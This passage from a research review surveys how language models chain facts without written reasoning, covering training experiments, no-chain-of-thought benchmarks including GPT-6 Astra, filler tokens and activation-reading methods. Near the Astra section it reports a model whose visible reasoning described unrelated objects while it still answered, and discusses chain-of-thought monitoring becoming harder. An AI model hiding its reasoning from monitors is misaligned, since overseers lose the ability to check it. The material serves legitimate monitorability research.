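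Yao and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about how the network moves information, the number of layers $L$ must grow in proportion to the number of hops $k$. The bound is $L \geq k/(8pdH)$, where $p$ is the bits of precision, $d$ the length of the vectors and $H$ the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. This is very weak in practice, since with 16-bit precision and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it requires a second layer only beyond a million hops. Their experiments are better evidence that depth matters. On the smaller dataset, a two-layer network answered 31% of two-hop questions correctly and a three-layer network answered 96%. Four-hop questions took five layers to reach 95%.

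### Invented facts taught to capable models

These small networks were trained only on their artificial world. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to models that had already learned from the web, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The facts came in 693 linked pairs, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also contained two-hop questions ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with answers, some giving the reasoning and some not. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, each in 30 different wordings.

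The models were then tested on two-hop questions about those 243. All of them recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well when they could write the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they were at chance. For the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure it, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a city picked at random from the other answers. So 450 demonstrations had not taught the models to make the inference without writing out the intermediate step.

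Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B, but neither worked. One forced the first fact of each pair into the early layers and the second into later ones. The other added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally while it read the question. With this signal, the model learned to represent the spouses in its training questions but not in new ones.

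The result changed when only one fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew from the web that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, it answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any steps, well above chance. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled. No text could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

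Balesni and colleagues do not know why a real fact makes such a difference, but the findings of Wang and colleagues suggest one reason. In all these questions, the real fact supplied the second hop. The fact of who created Scala has probably been used indirectly many times in web text, so the model may already have had it in a form that a second look-up can use. Facts about Hay had not been used this way in web text. The failed attempt to place facts in the right layers counts somewhat against this explanation, because it put the second fact where it should be according to Wang and colleagues' account. The model may also need practice in using the particular fact for a second look-up.

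Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, varied that practice directly. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, birthplace and employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on everyone's biography. For half the people, the text also included two-hop statements, some leaving out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others naming it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest.

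A model trained without any two-hop statements answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements that left out the friend's name raised two-hop accuracy to 54% for people in the exposed half, and adding a mixture of formats raised it to 76%. Accuracy was only 2% when the statements always named the friend. When the text names the friend, the model can predict the birthplace from that name, so it gets no practice at working out who the friend is. For people in the other half, two-hop accuracy was 1% or 2% whatever the training text contained.

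The 76% isn't good evidence of reasoning, because the two-hop statements in the training text covered the same people as the test questions. A model could have read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford and recalled it. Three-hop accuracy was also only about 1% or 2% in every condition, and it should have been higher if the models had learned a general way to follow links. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people.

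They also conclude that exposure to such contexts is necessary for combining facts silently. If this means that every person in the question needs exposure, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a counterexample, because no text had used her in a two-hop statement. But the friends of unexposed people in their data were always unexposed too, so the experiment can't show whose lack of exposure mattered. A follow-up could give an unexposed person an exposed friend, and the results on Nadia suggest that the model might then combine the facts.

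Facts can also become easier to combine when they appear together. When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts of a pair in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions immediately. They suggest that the first person then becomes directly predictive of the city, which would be closer to a learned association than to two look-ups. In ordinary training, developers often join several unrelated documents to fill each training sequence, a practice called packing.

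In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models further on Wikipedia articles and tested the effect of packing several articles into each training sequence. They grouped articles that a benchmark lists for the same question, including some irrelevant ones. With six articles per sequence instead of one, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 57% to 68% on one benchmark and from 62% to 79% on another. In a smaller model, the gain mostly vanished when tokens could not draw on other articles in the sequence, and packing with a fixed grouping did slightly worse than no packing.

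But these models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, so the experiment gives little evidence about reasoning in a single forward pass. The articles are also real and on the web. The study supports the narrower claim that reading related texts side by side helps a model retrieve the right ones later.

### Networks that take over the written steps

Gradual training can teach a network to do internally the steps it once wrote out. Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) started with arithmetic problems that included worked steps and removed the steps from the training data a little at a time, until only a small fraction remained. At each stage the network can already do most of the problem and has only a little more to learn, whereas the parity learner's loss doesn't fall until it has learned the whole computation. The progression from two hops to four probably worked for the same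 reason. Balesni and colleagues point out that a network can do some arithmetic steps in parallel, so the success may not extend to strictly sequential problems. The method also needs written steps to start from, which answers alone don't supply.

In part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, Tian Ye and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial school maths problems with worked solutions. Using probes, they showed that a network had already worked out which quantities the answer would need before it wrote the first sentence of a solution. Suppose a problem gives the number of pens in a box, the number of boxes in a bag and the price of the bag, and asks how many pens the bag holds. A good solution uses the first two numbers and leaves out the price without explaining why, so a network has to work back from the question to predict the opening line well.

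Here prediction did lead a network to reconstruct reasoning that the text omits, and the conditions were favourable. Every training solution depends on the choice of quantities, a wrong choice makes many later tokens harder to predict, and the calculations are written out. Ye and colleagues also found that networks could learn some of the problems only with enough layers, which is expected if much of the planning has to happen in the forward pass before the first word.

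## Tests of language models that must answer at once

Researchers can't control the training data of a finished commercial model, as they can for a small network they train themselves. They can still ask the model a question, forbid any written working and check the answer, which is a black-box test because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The test measures how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but only through the answers it gets right.

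### Stopping a model from writing its reasoning

Recent models tend to write a chain of thought unless something stops them, so testers usually combine several methods to prevent it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how well models do mathematics without writing out their reasoning. His prompt told the model to reply with only a number and showed it ten other problems, each followed directly by its answer, before the real one. With Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

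*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar setup for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The testers used a system prompt to instruct Astra to give the final answer as the first token. They then checked the number of hidden reasoning tokens that OpenAI's interface returns with each reply, which was zero in all 71,000 replies of one batch.

That check relies on the company's own count. Indirect evidence also suggests that Astra does no hidden reasoning before it answers. A model that did would rarely fail questions that take a few lines of reasoning, and Astra still fails many of them.

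Even a model that must answer at once can start working before the question ends, because it processes every token of the question. Each further token of its answer brings another forward pass. A model that writes a computer program as its answer can do some of its reasoning in the program, so the Astra tests separate 31 benchmarks with one-token answers from six that require longer output.

Even when a test perfectly enforces immediate answers, a model may answer correctly through recall or a shortcut. It may answer incorrectly because it lacks a fact, or because the prompt failed to bring out an ability it has. Much of the work in this area involves choosing questions that leave fewer possible explanations for an answer.

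### The compositionality gap and shortcuts

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose component questions it answers correctly. A model adds to the gap if it can name the singer of "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother, but can't name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The measure excludes questions where the model lacks one of the facts.

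Some of these tests do not exclude questions that the model can get right through a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the country is the United States. But plenty of text mentions the American actress and the United States together, and "United States" is a good guess for many questions that ask for a country. They estimate that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset are open to such shortcuts. They also criticise the questions of Press and colleagues, who tried to combine facts that were unlikely to appear together in training text but did not check the combinations against any actual text.

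Yang and colleagues therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and kept a question only if its first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions where part of a name gives the answer away, such as the country of the University of Washington. Commercial models are trained on other data, so the search can't guarantee that a model never saw the two entities together. As a further check, they repeated the search with Google on the whole web, and results for some types of question remained strong.

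They tested 41 models and measured how often a model that knew both facts also answered the two-hop question without writing the bridge entity. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, as in "the country where this university is located has the national anthem named", but only about 5% or 6% of the time when it was a year, as in questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at this. With a chain of thought, the success rate was much higher, varied less between types of bridge and improved clearly with size.

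The overall score on such a test depends almost entirely on which questions remain after filtering. Of the 7,232 that remained, 6,975 have a year as the unstated intermediate step and only 166 have a country, so an average over all of them would make the best models look almost incapable of the task. The 80% figure, however, comes from a small set of questions, mostly about anthems and country codes.

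The experiments with invented facts suggest a possible reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues found that a network could use a fact for the second hop only if it had practiced this in training. Web text often links a person or a university to something about their country without naming the country, but it seldom links a person to the Nobel laureate of their birth year. This explanation is a guess, but it would also explain why size helps so little, since a larger model trained on similar text gets no more practice of the right kind.

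### Competition problems without working

Mathematics problems test more kinds of reasoning step than factual questions do. Greenblatt assembled 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, which makes $7 \times 5 \times 3 = 105$. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model from Anthropic, answered this correctly without writing out any steps. It failed when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The answer is eight, and finding it requires checking many cases or doing some algebra on the digits.

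Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could write out its reasoning.

Memorised answers could inflate the first figure, and Greenblatt found signs of this in the better-known collections he tried first. On past papers of the main American contests, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without writing out any working, and it was no less likely to get hard problems right than easy ones. On his own set, accuracy fell smoothly as problems got harder, as one would expect if the model was solving them. He thinks most of these problems are probably in the training text too, though usually not next to their answers.

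He measured how much work the model does in a single pass by its time horizon. Each problem has an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person, and a curve relates the model's success rate to that time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. With the problem repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take a skilled person three to four minutes.

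The weak point is that no people were timed. Instead, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. If all its estimates are double the true times, the horizon is doubled too, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The model may also give shorter times to problems that it finds easy itself, which would make its success rate fall with difficulty more neatly than it would with real timings.

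### Filler tokens

Greenblatt also lengthened the prompt without adding information. Some prompts had the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, and others repeated the problem several times. Adding the numbers raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, as did giving the problem five times. Lorem ipsum placeholder text worked as well as the numbers. On long strings of arithmetic the gain from filler was larger, from 47% to 59%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from 2024.

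Filler gives the network more token positions at which to compute results that the last position can use. It does not add layers, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays the same. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that filler increases the time horizon about 1.3-fold, and it fits the gain on arithmetic, where a network can work out several brackets at the same time. He notes that his results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic inside the problems. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to learn what it computes at the extra positions, because accuracy can't show this.

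The effect is also erratic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic when Greenblatt added filler, but rose to 68% when he repeated the problem instead. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested many kinds of filler on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B. All of them helped on a task of counting variables, and none helped on arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points in one setup, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought it close to zero. So a low score on a test without written working may partly reflect the prompt's wording and layout.

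### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did far better on these tests than OpenAI's earlier models. *Think Fast*, a set of benchmarks for answers without written reasoning, came out in June 2026 with results for GPT-5.5. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on the same questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
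| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The lookup task chains up to ten look-ups, and Astra made no mistakes even at ten. The mathematics problems appear to be nearly the same set that Greenblatt collected, on which Opus 4.5 scored 45%. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler still raised Astra's score on these problems by about 12 points, although on one other benchmark just ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The two runs differed in small ways, including the system prompt and the number of answers sampled per question, but these differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points.

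The time horizon is much less certain. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and few of the rest contain problems that take people hours, so the curve hardly falls and gives little evidence of where it crosses 50%. The direct fit gives 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond anything in the tests. The testers therefore added ten invented benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

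A reader objected that the curve did not predict those zeros. The testers replied that a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores predicts nothing useful, and that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only a minute or two. The estimate for Astra is over an hour with one invented benchmark instead of ten, and can be as low as 13 minutes with 20. The testers' final estimate is "probably around 15-40 mins", compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, whose interval runs from under a minute to about an hour.

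A single horizon is hard to interpret partly because it covers very different abilities. Astra's horizon on competition mathematics is about 24 minutes, and the post cites an estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics from the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra's horizon on chess puzzles is around a minute, because people solve the puzzles in the set so quickly. The accuracy figures are better evidence of the jump than the horizon.

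### One question, with hops removed

Astra and its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also answered 24 questions that a tester wrote for the purpose, each at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. The most useful question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the international airport of a certain national capital. That capital is the one farthest downstream on the longest river that runs through Albert Einstein's birth city.

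Einstein was born in Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube. The Danube passes four national capitals (Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade), and Belgrade is the farthest downstream. Its airport is named after Nikola Tesla. "Tesla" has five letters, and element 5 is boron. The question therefore takes six steps, each of which depends on the one before. Shorter versions of the question include some of the early results.

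| The question starts from | Steps left | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

With 50 attempts, the difference between 62% and 70% could be noise, but the drop from 100% to 20% is too large for that. The drop also suggests that Astra didn't rely only on a shortcut. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could go straight from "inventor" and "airport" to Tesla without finding the city, but it would then do equally well in all four versions. Guessing doesn't explain the results either. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a blind guess among the matching elements would be right perhaps one time in six, which is close to Astra's score on the longest version but far below its scores on the others.

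These results come from repeated attempts at variants of one question, and another question with the same number of steps could give quite different results. One prompt asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake (rice, so Richard Feynman). Astra was right every time and Sol never was. Describing sake as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its flag nominally adds two steps, and Astra still made no mistakes. But Japan, sake and rice occur together so often that the longer version may be hardly any harder for a network.

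The results on these questions fit badly with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Someone who knew the relevant facts could probably get from Einstein to boron in less than two minutes, and Astra usually failed. The time a person takes is a poor guide to what a network can do in one pass. People spend much of their time on arithmetic and writing, which a network can do quickly or in parallel, but they need very little time for a chain of six look-ups.

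OpenAI's tests are consistent with Astra doing more without writing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and has "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". In one example, a prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, but its answer was still correct. However, that question requires recall more than reasoning. OpenAI found that when a task does require written reasoning, Astra doesn't seem able to hide it inside unrelated text.

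### Open models a month later

Open models were much weaker in tests published in October. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them with reasoning switched off. They built questions that chain one to six facts, or hops, from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", and asked each model only the questions whose individual facts it knew. Their three main models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory. On questions with four or more hops, none got more than 12%.

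Even these figures may overstate the models' ability. Detkov and colleagues dropped chains in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in Wikidata, but unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not search training text. *Jaws* and the year 1946 have no such link, yet any article about Steven Spielberg is likely to contain both.

The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced every name with an invented one, so the models could not rely on memory, and mixed the chain with 16 others that used the same relations. All three models then correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. So these networks can run several dependent steps in one pass, and their trouble with facts from memory seems to come mostly from recalling the second one.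 This may also be why Astra handles ten look-ups perfectly but has trouble with the Danube question, if, as its name suggests, the lookup task puts its facts in the prompt.

Having the facts in the prompt does not help with every task. Detkov and colleagues also listed the links of a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links away from a given one. The three models could name a direct neighbour almost every time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is closer to search than to following a single chain, because the model has to look at all the neighbours' neighbours and rule out those also linked directly to the start.

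### What explains the jump

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for the looped design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes a version in which the loop covers only some of the layers. A 32-layer model that ran every layer twice would take as many successive steps as a 64-layer model, but would store only half as many layers of parameters. The developer can choose the number of loops. Huginn, a research model from 2025, ran up to 64 loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four.

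Looping could especially help with multi-hop questions, because the second pass goes back through layers that already hold the next fact. On this account, the number of chances to retrieve a fact matters more than the total depth. Wang and colleagues saw a small gain like this when the two halves of their network shared parameters, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes a looped design for the same reason. The network can also carry a whole vector from one loop to the next, whereas a chain of thought passes on one token at a time.

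OpenAI rejects the idea that architecture is what matters. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour) may get harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI attributes what Astra can do without writing to the model being more capable in general. Some outside specialists in model design agree. They expect looping to help a little for a given amount of computation, and credit most of Astra's progress to better training methods and data.

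Yao and colleagues' results give this some support, since more examples or a better order of examples let their GPT-2 answer four-hop questions without extra layers. Still, calling a model "more capable" doesn't explain how it improved. A model that chains five look-ups where its predecessor managed two or three must be doing something different within the forward pass. It might fit each step into fewer layers, store facts where later layers can use them, or pass through the same layers again.

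Even a twofold increase in depth could also be a concern. The *Think Fast* tests on open models suggested that a 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the time horizon. Doubling the layers would then give $\ln 2 / \ln 1.3 \approx 2.6$ doublings, or about a sixfold increase, which would take GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. This matches Astra's estimate partly by luck, because Pachocki gave a limit relative to GPT-4 rather than a measured increase over GPT-5.5, the 1.3 figure comes from comparisons with several confounders, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. But the calculation shows that a modest change in depth could be enough to produce an increase of this size.

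The remaining possible explanation is contamination. Competition problems and chess puzzles circulate widely, and if Astra had trained on the test problems with their answers, its scores on them would mean little. Contamination is a poor explanation for its scores on the questions about airports and physicists, which were newly written to test Astra. It may have raised the mathematics score somewhat, but Astra's success rate there falls as the estimated solving time rises, the pattern Greenblatt looked for as a sign that a model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

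Running Astra with different numbers of loops would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training, but only OpenAI can do that. In comments quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Greenblatt asks OpenAI whether it has set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it, and whether the model would perform correspondingly better if it did.

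## What happens inside a language model between question and answer

Testing only a model's answers can't show how it got from Einstein's birth city to boron. Researchers can record the activations of an open model such as Llama or DeepSeek while it processes a question, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers can do the same with Claude. These methods give more direct evidence about unstated steps than accuracy does, although each can mislead.

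### Reading activations and changing them

Yang and colleagues looked for "Stevie" with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's vector as though it were the last layer's output. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes every layer encodes a concept in the same way. Early layers often don't, so the lens can miss a concept that is present there.

A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to translate the vector into words. The researcher writes a different prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends in a placeholder. A copy of the vector then replaces the placeholder's own vector. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

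A probe is trained on examples, typically the activations from many questions, each labelled with the intermediate result. It can find information that the logit lens misses, but it can also do part of the calculation itself. In the squares problem, $n$ is $(35-1)/2$, so a probe that only multiplies and adds could output 17 from activations that represent only 35. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They point out that a score near the baseline doesn't show that the information is absent, only that this probe couldn't recover it from that position and prompt.

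Activation patching gives stronger evidence when the output changes to fit the copied activations. If nothing changes, the network may carry the same information by another route. Patching can also put a network into a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Reading a model's activations and changing them can lead to different conclusions about which ones matter. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small network with six hidden steps, which are extra positions where it produces vectors instead of words. Its task was to multiply two numbers, add 1, keep the remainder after dividing by 50, and then do the same again with the result and a third number. A probe could read the intermediate result at all six steps. Liang and Pan then corrupted the second number and restored the original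 activations one step at a time. Restoring either of the first two steps usually recovered the correct answer, but restoring any of the later ones never did, even though the intermediate result was readable there.

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) treats results from probes alone as suggestive and gives the most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation fixed.

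### One two-hop question, layer by layer

Yang and colleagues found both hops in about 40% of cases, but the evidence is fairly good for the first hop and weaker for the second. For the first, the internal signal for the bridge entity was stronger with the right song in the prompt than with a different song in 71% of cases in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 78% in the largest, where chance would give 50%. For the second, raising that signal moved the output the right way in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, which is only a little better than chance and doesn't improve with size.

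These figures come from whichever layer gave the best result, which inflates them for both hops. In the smallest model, the first-hop effect was most frequent in the last layer. No later layer can use that layer's output, so a bridge entity that appears only there can't help with the second hop.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined this timing in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude some shortcuts, they removed prompts the model still answered correctly without the song or without the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes to find the layer at which each name first becomes readable. They also blocked the connection from "Imagine" to the final word, "is", seven layers at a time, to find when information moves between them.

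The table gives the average layer at which each event first occurred in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The wrong answers are all to questions where the model had learned both facts.

| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information from "Imagine" reaches "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, the steps occur in the order expected of two look-ups in sequence. When it fails, information on average leaves "Imagine" before the model has found John Lennon there. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Biran and colleagues used a looser test for wrong answers, which can find an effect sooner. They counted a connection as important for right answers if blocking it made the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the output was enough.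 The bridge entity (here, John Lennon) was also readable in only 46% of cases. In LLaMA 2 13B, a larger model from the previous generation, it appeared no later in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention they call back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer and reran the network from there. If early layers store the fact about Lennon's wife and later ones don't, this gives the model another chance to retrieve it. Across six models, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers.

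That is the share of questions for which at least one choice of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such choices, and disturbing a network can turn its second most likely answer into its first, so some of the corrections may be luck. Biran and colleagues don't present the technique as a practical method, because it isn't clear in advance which layers to choose. But the result fits the grokking experiments, where a network couldn't use a fact for the second hop unless its later layers had their own copy, and it supports the idea that looping would help with such questions.

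### Texas, then Austin

Changing the intermediate result is a more direct test of whether the second hop depends on the first. Lindsey and colleagues first built a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features strengthened which others on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", activated features that promote the word "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

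The copy only approximates Claude, so they tested this account on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital almost unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. The California features in the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Substituting places that aren't American states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the second look-up is set up to take a state.

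This is the best single demonstration that a commercial model uses an intermediate result it hasn't written down, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in this example, the model partly derives the answer in two steps and partly recalls it through a direct association.

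### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of models resolving hops in sequence comes from studying questions with only two hops. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops, in Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J. If the hops were resolved in sequence, the answer to a longer question should become readable in a later layer, but in Llama 3 8B it became readable in an earlier one.

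| Hops in the question | First bridge entity readable (average layer) | Final answer readable (average layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at the end of the question in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity appeared at the position of the question's subject. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. GPT-J showed it less clearly. On the 42 four-hop questions it answered correctly, the answer still appeared in a later layer on average than the first bridge entity.

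Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely relevant entities at once, at several positions in the question. The last few words may bring up likely answers before the network has identified the subject of the question. Later layers then use attention to select the answer with the most support. On this account, an orderly chain from Lennon to Ono is just the most probable path through a broader process of recall. To test whether the early recall matters, they disturbed activations at the last few words. In GPT-J, this reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing those at the subject did, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, the last words mattered much less.

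Biran and colleagues think the network fails because it finds the bridge entity too late for the layers that could use it. Liu and colleagues think the question as worded often doesn't bring up the later facts, even though the model gives them when asked directly. In other cases the answer does come up, but later layers don't strengthen it enough to outweigh the bridge entities. Back-patching could help under either explanation, since it gives the network another chance to recall the fact and more layers to use it in.

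Liu and colleagues saw no inversion on two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict the findings about Dallas or "Imagine". The inversion on longer questions may also come from which questions the model gets right. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact. In tests by Detkov and colleagues, much stronger open models got at most 12% right on questions of that length from memory. The questions and scoring differ, but the large gap suggests that many of the answers Llama got right were guessable. If so, layer-order inversion may mostly be the internal effect of shortcuts, which Liu and colleagues describe as early recall that directly decides the answer.

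Intermediate results can also be missing because the network doesn't need them. When Liang and Pan gave their network four or more rounds of multiplying and adding, only the last one or two intermediate numbers were readable. They kept only the remainder after dividing by 50, so different numbers often led to the same result. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so later results don't depend on which number came before. When they divided by a prime number instead, different numbers stayed different unless a multiplier was zero. Accuracy then fell, and the readable steps largely disappeared.

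### Calculations behind dots

Greenblatt's finding that filler tokens raise accuracy left open what a model computes at those positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, which is $74+6=80$. With ten filler dots between question and answer, the logit lens tended to show the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

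An experiment tested whether the answer depends on the dots by pairing questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that add the same number to a different fact. Only the activations at 100 dots were copied from one question to the other. The answer to the question that supplied the activations rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the dots carry information that the model uses, though usually not enough to make it give the other question's answer.

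On chains of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler dots in the same order across layers as in a single pass without dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This supports the view that filler gives a model more room for the computation it already does in one pass, rather than letting it do a hidden version of written reasoning.

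Brauer and colleagues could also recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 most prominent tokens across the dots and asked another language model to pick out the likely values, which it did correctly in 82% to 94% of cases. The intermediate values in their questions are easy to name, and a plan or a vague impression would be much harder to recover this way.

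Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improve on the logit lens by taking into account how later layers transform a vector. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, their Jacobian lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the network's own conversion from a final vector to a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. If $J_\ell$ left the vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because it averages over many texts, the Jacobian lens shows what a vector inclines the model to say at some point, whether or not the model says it now. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to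 five, for instance, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

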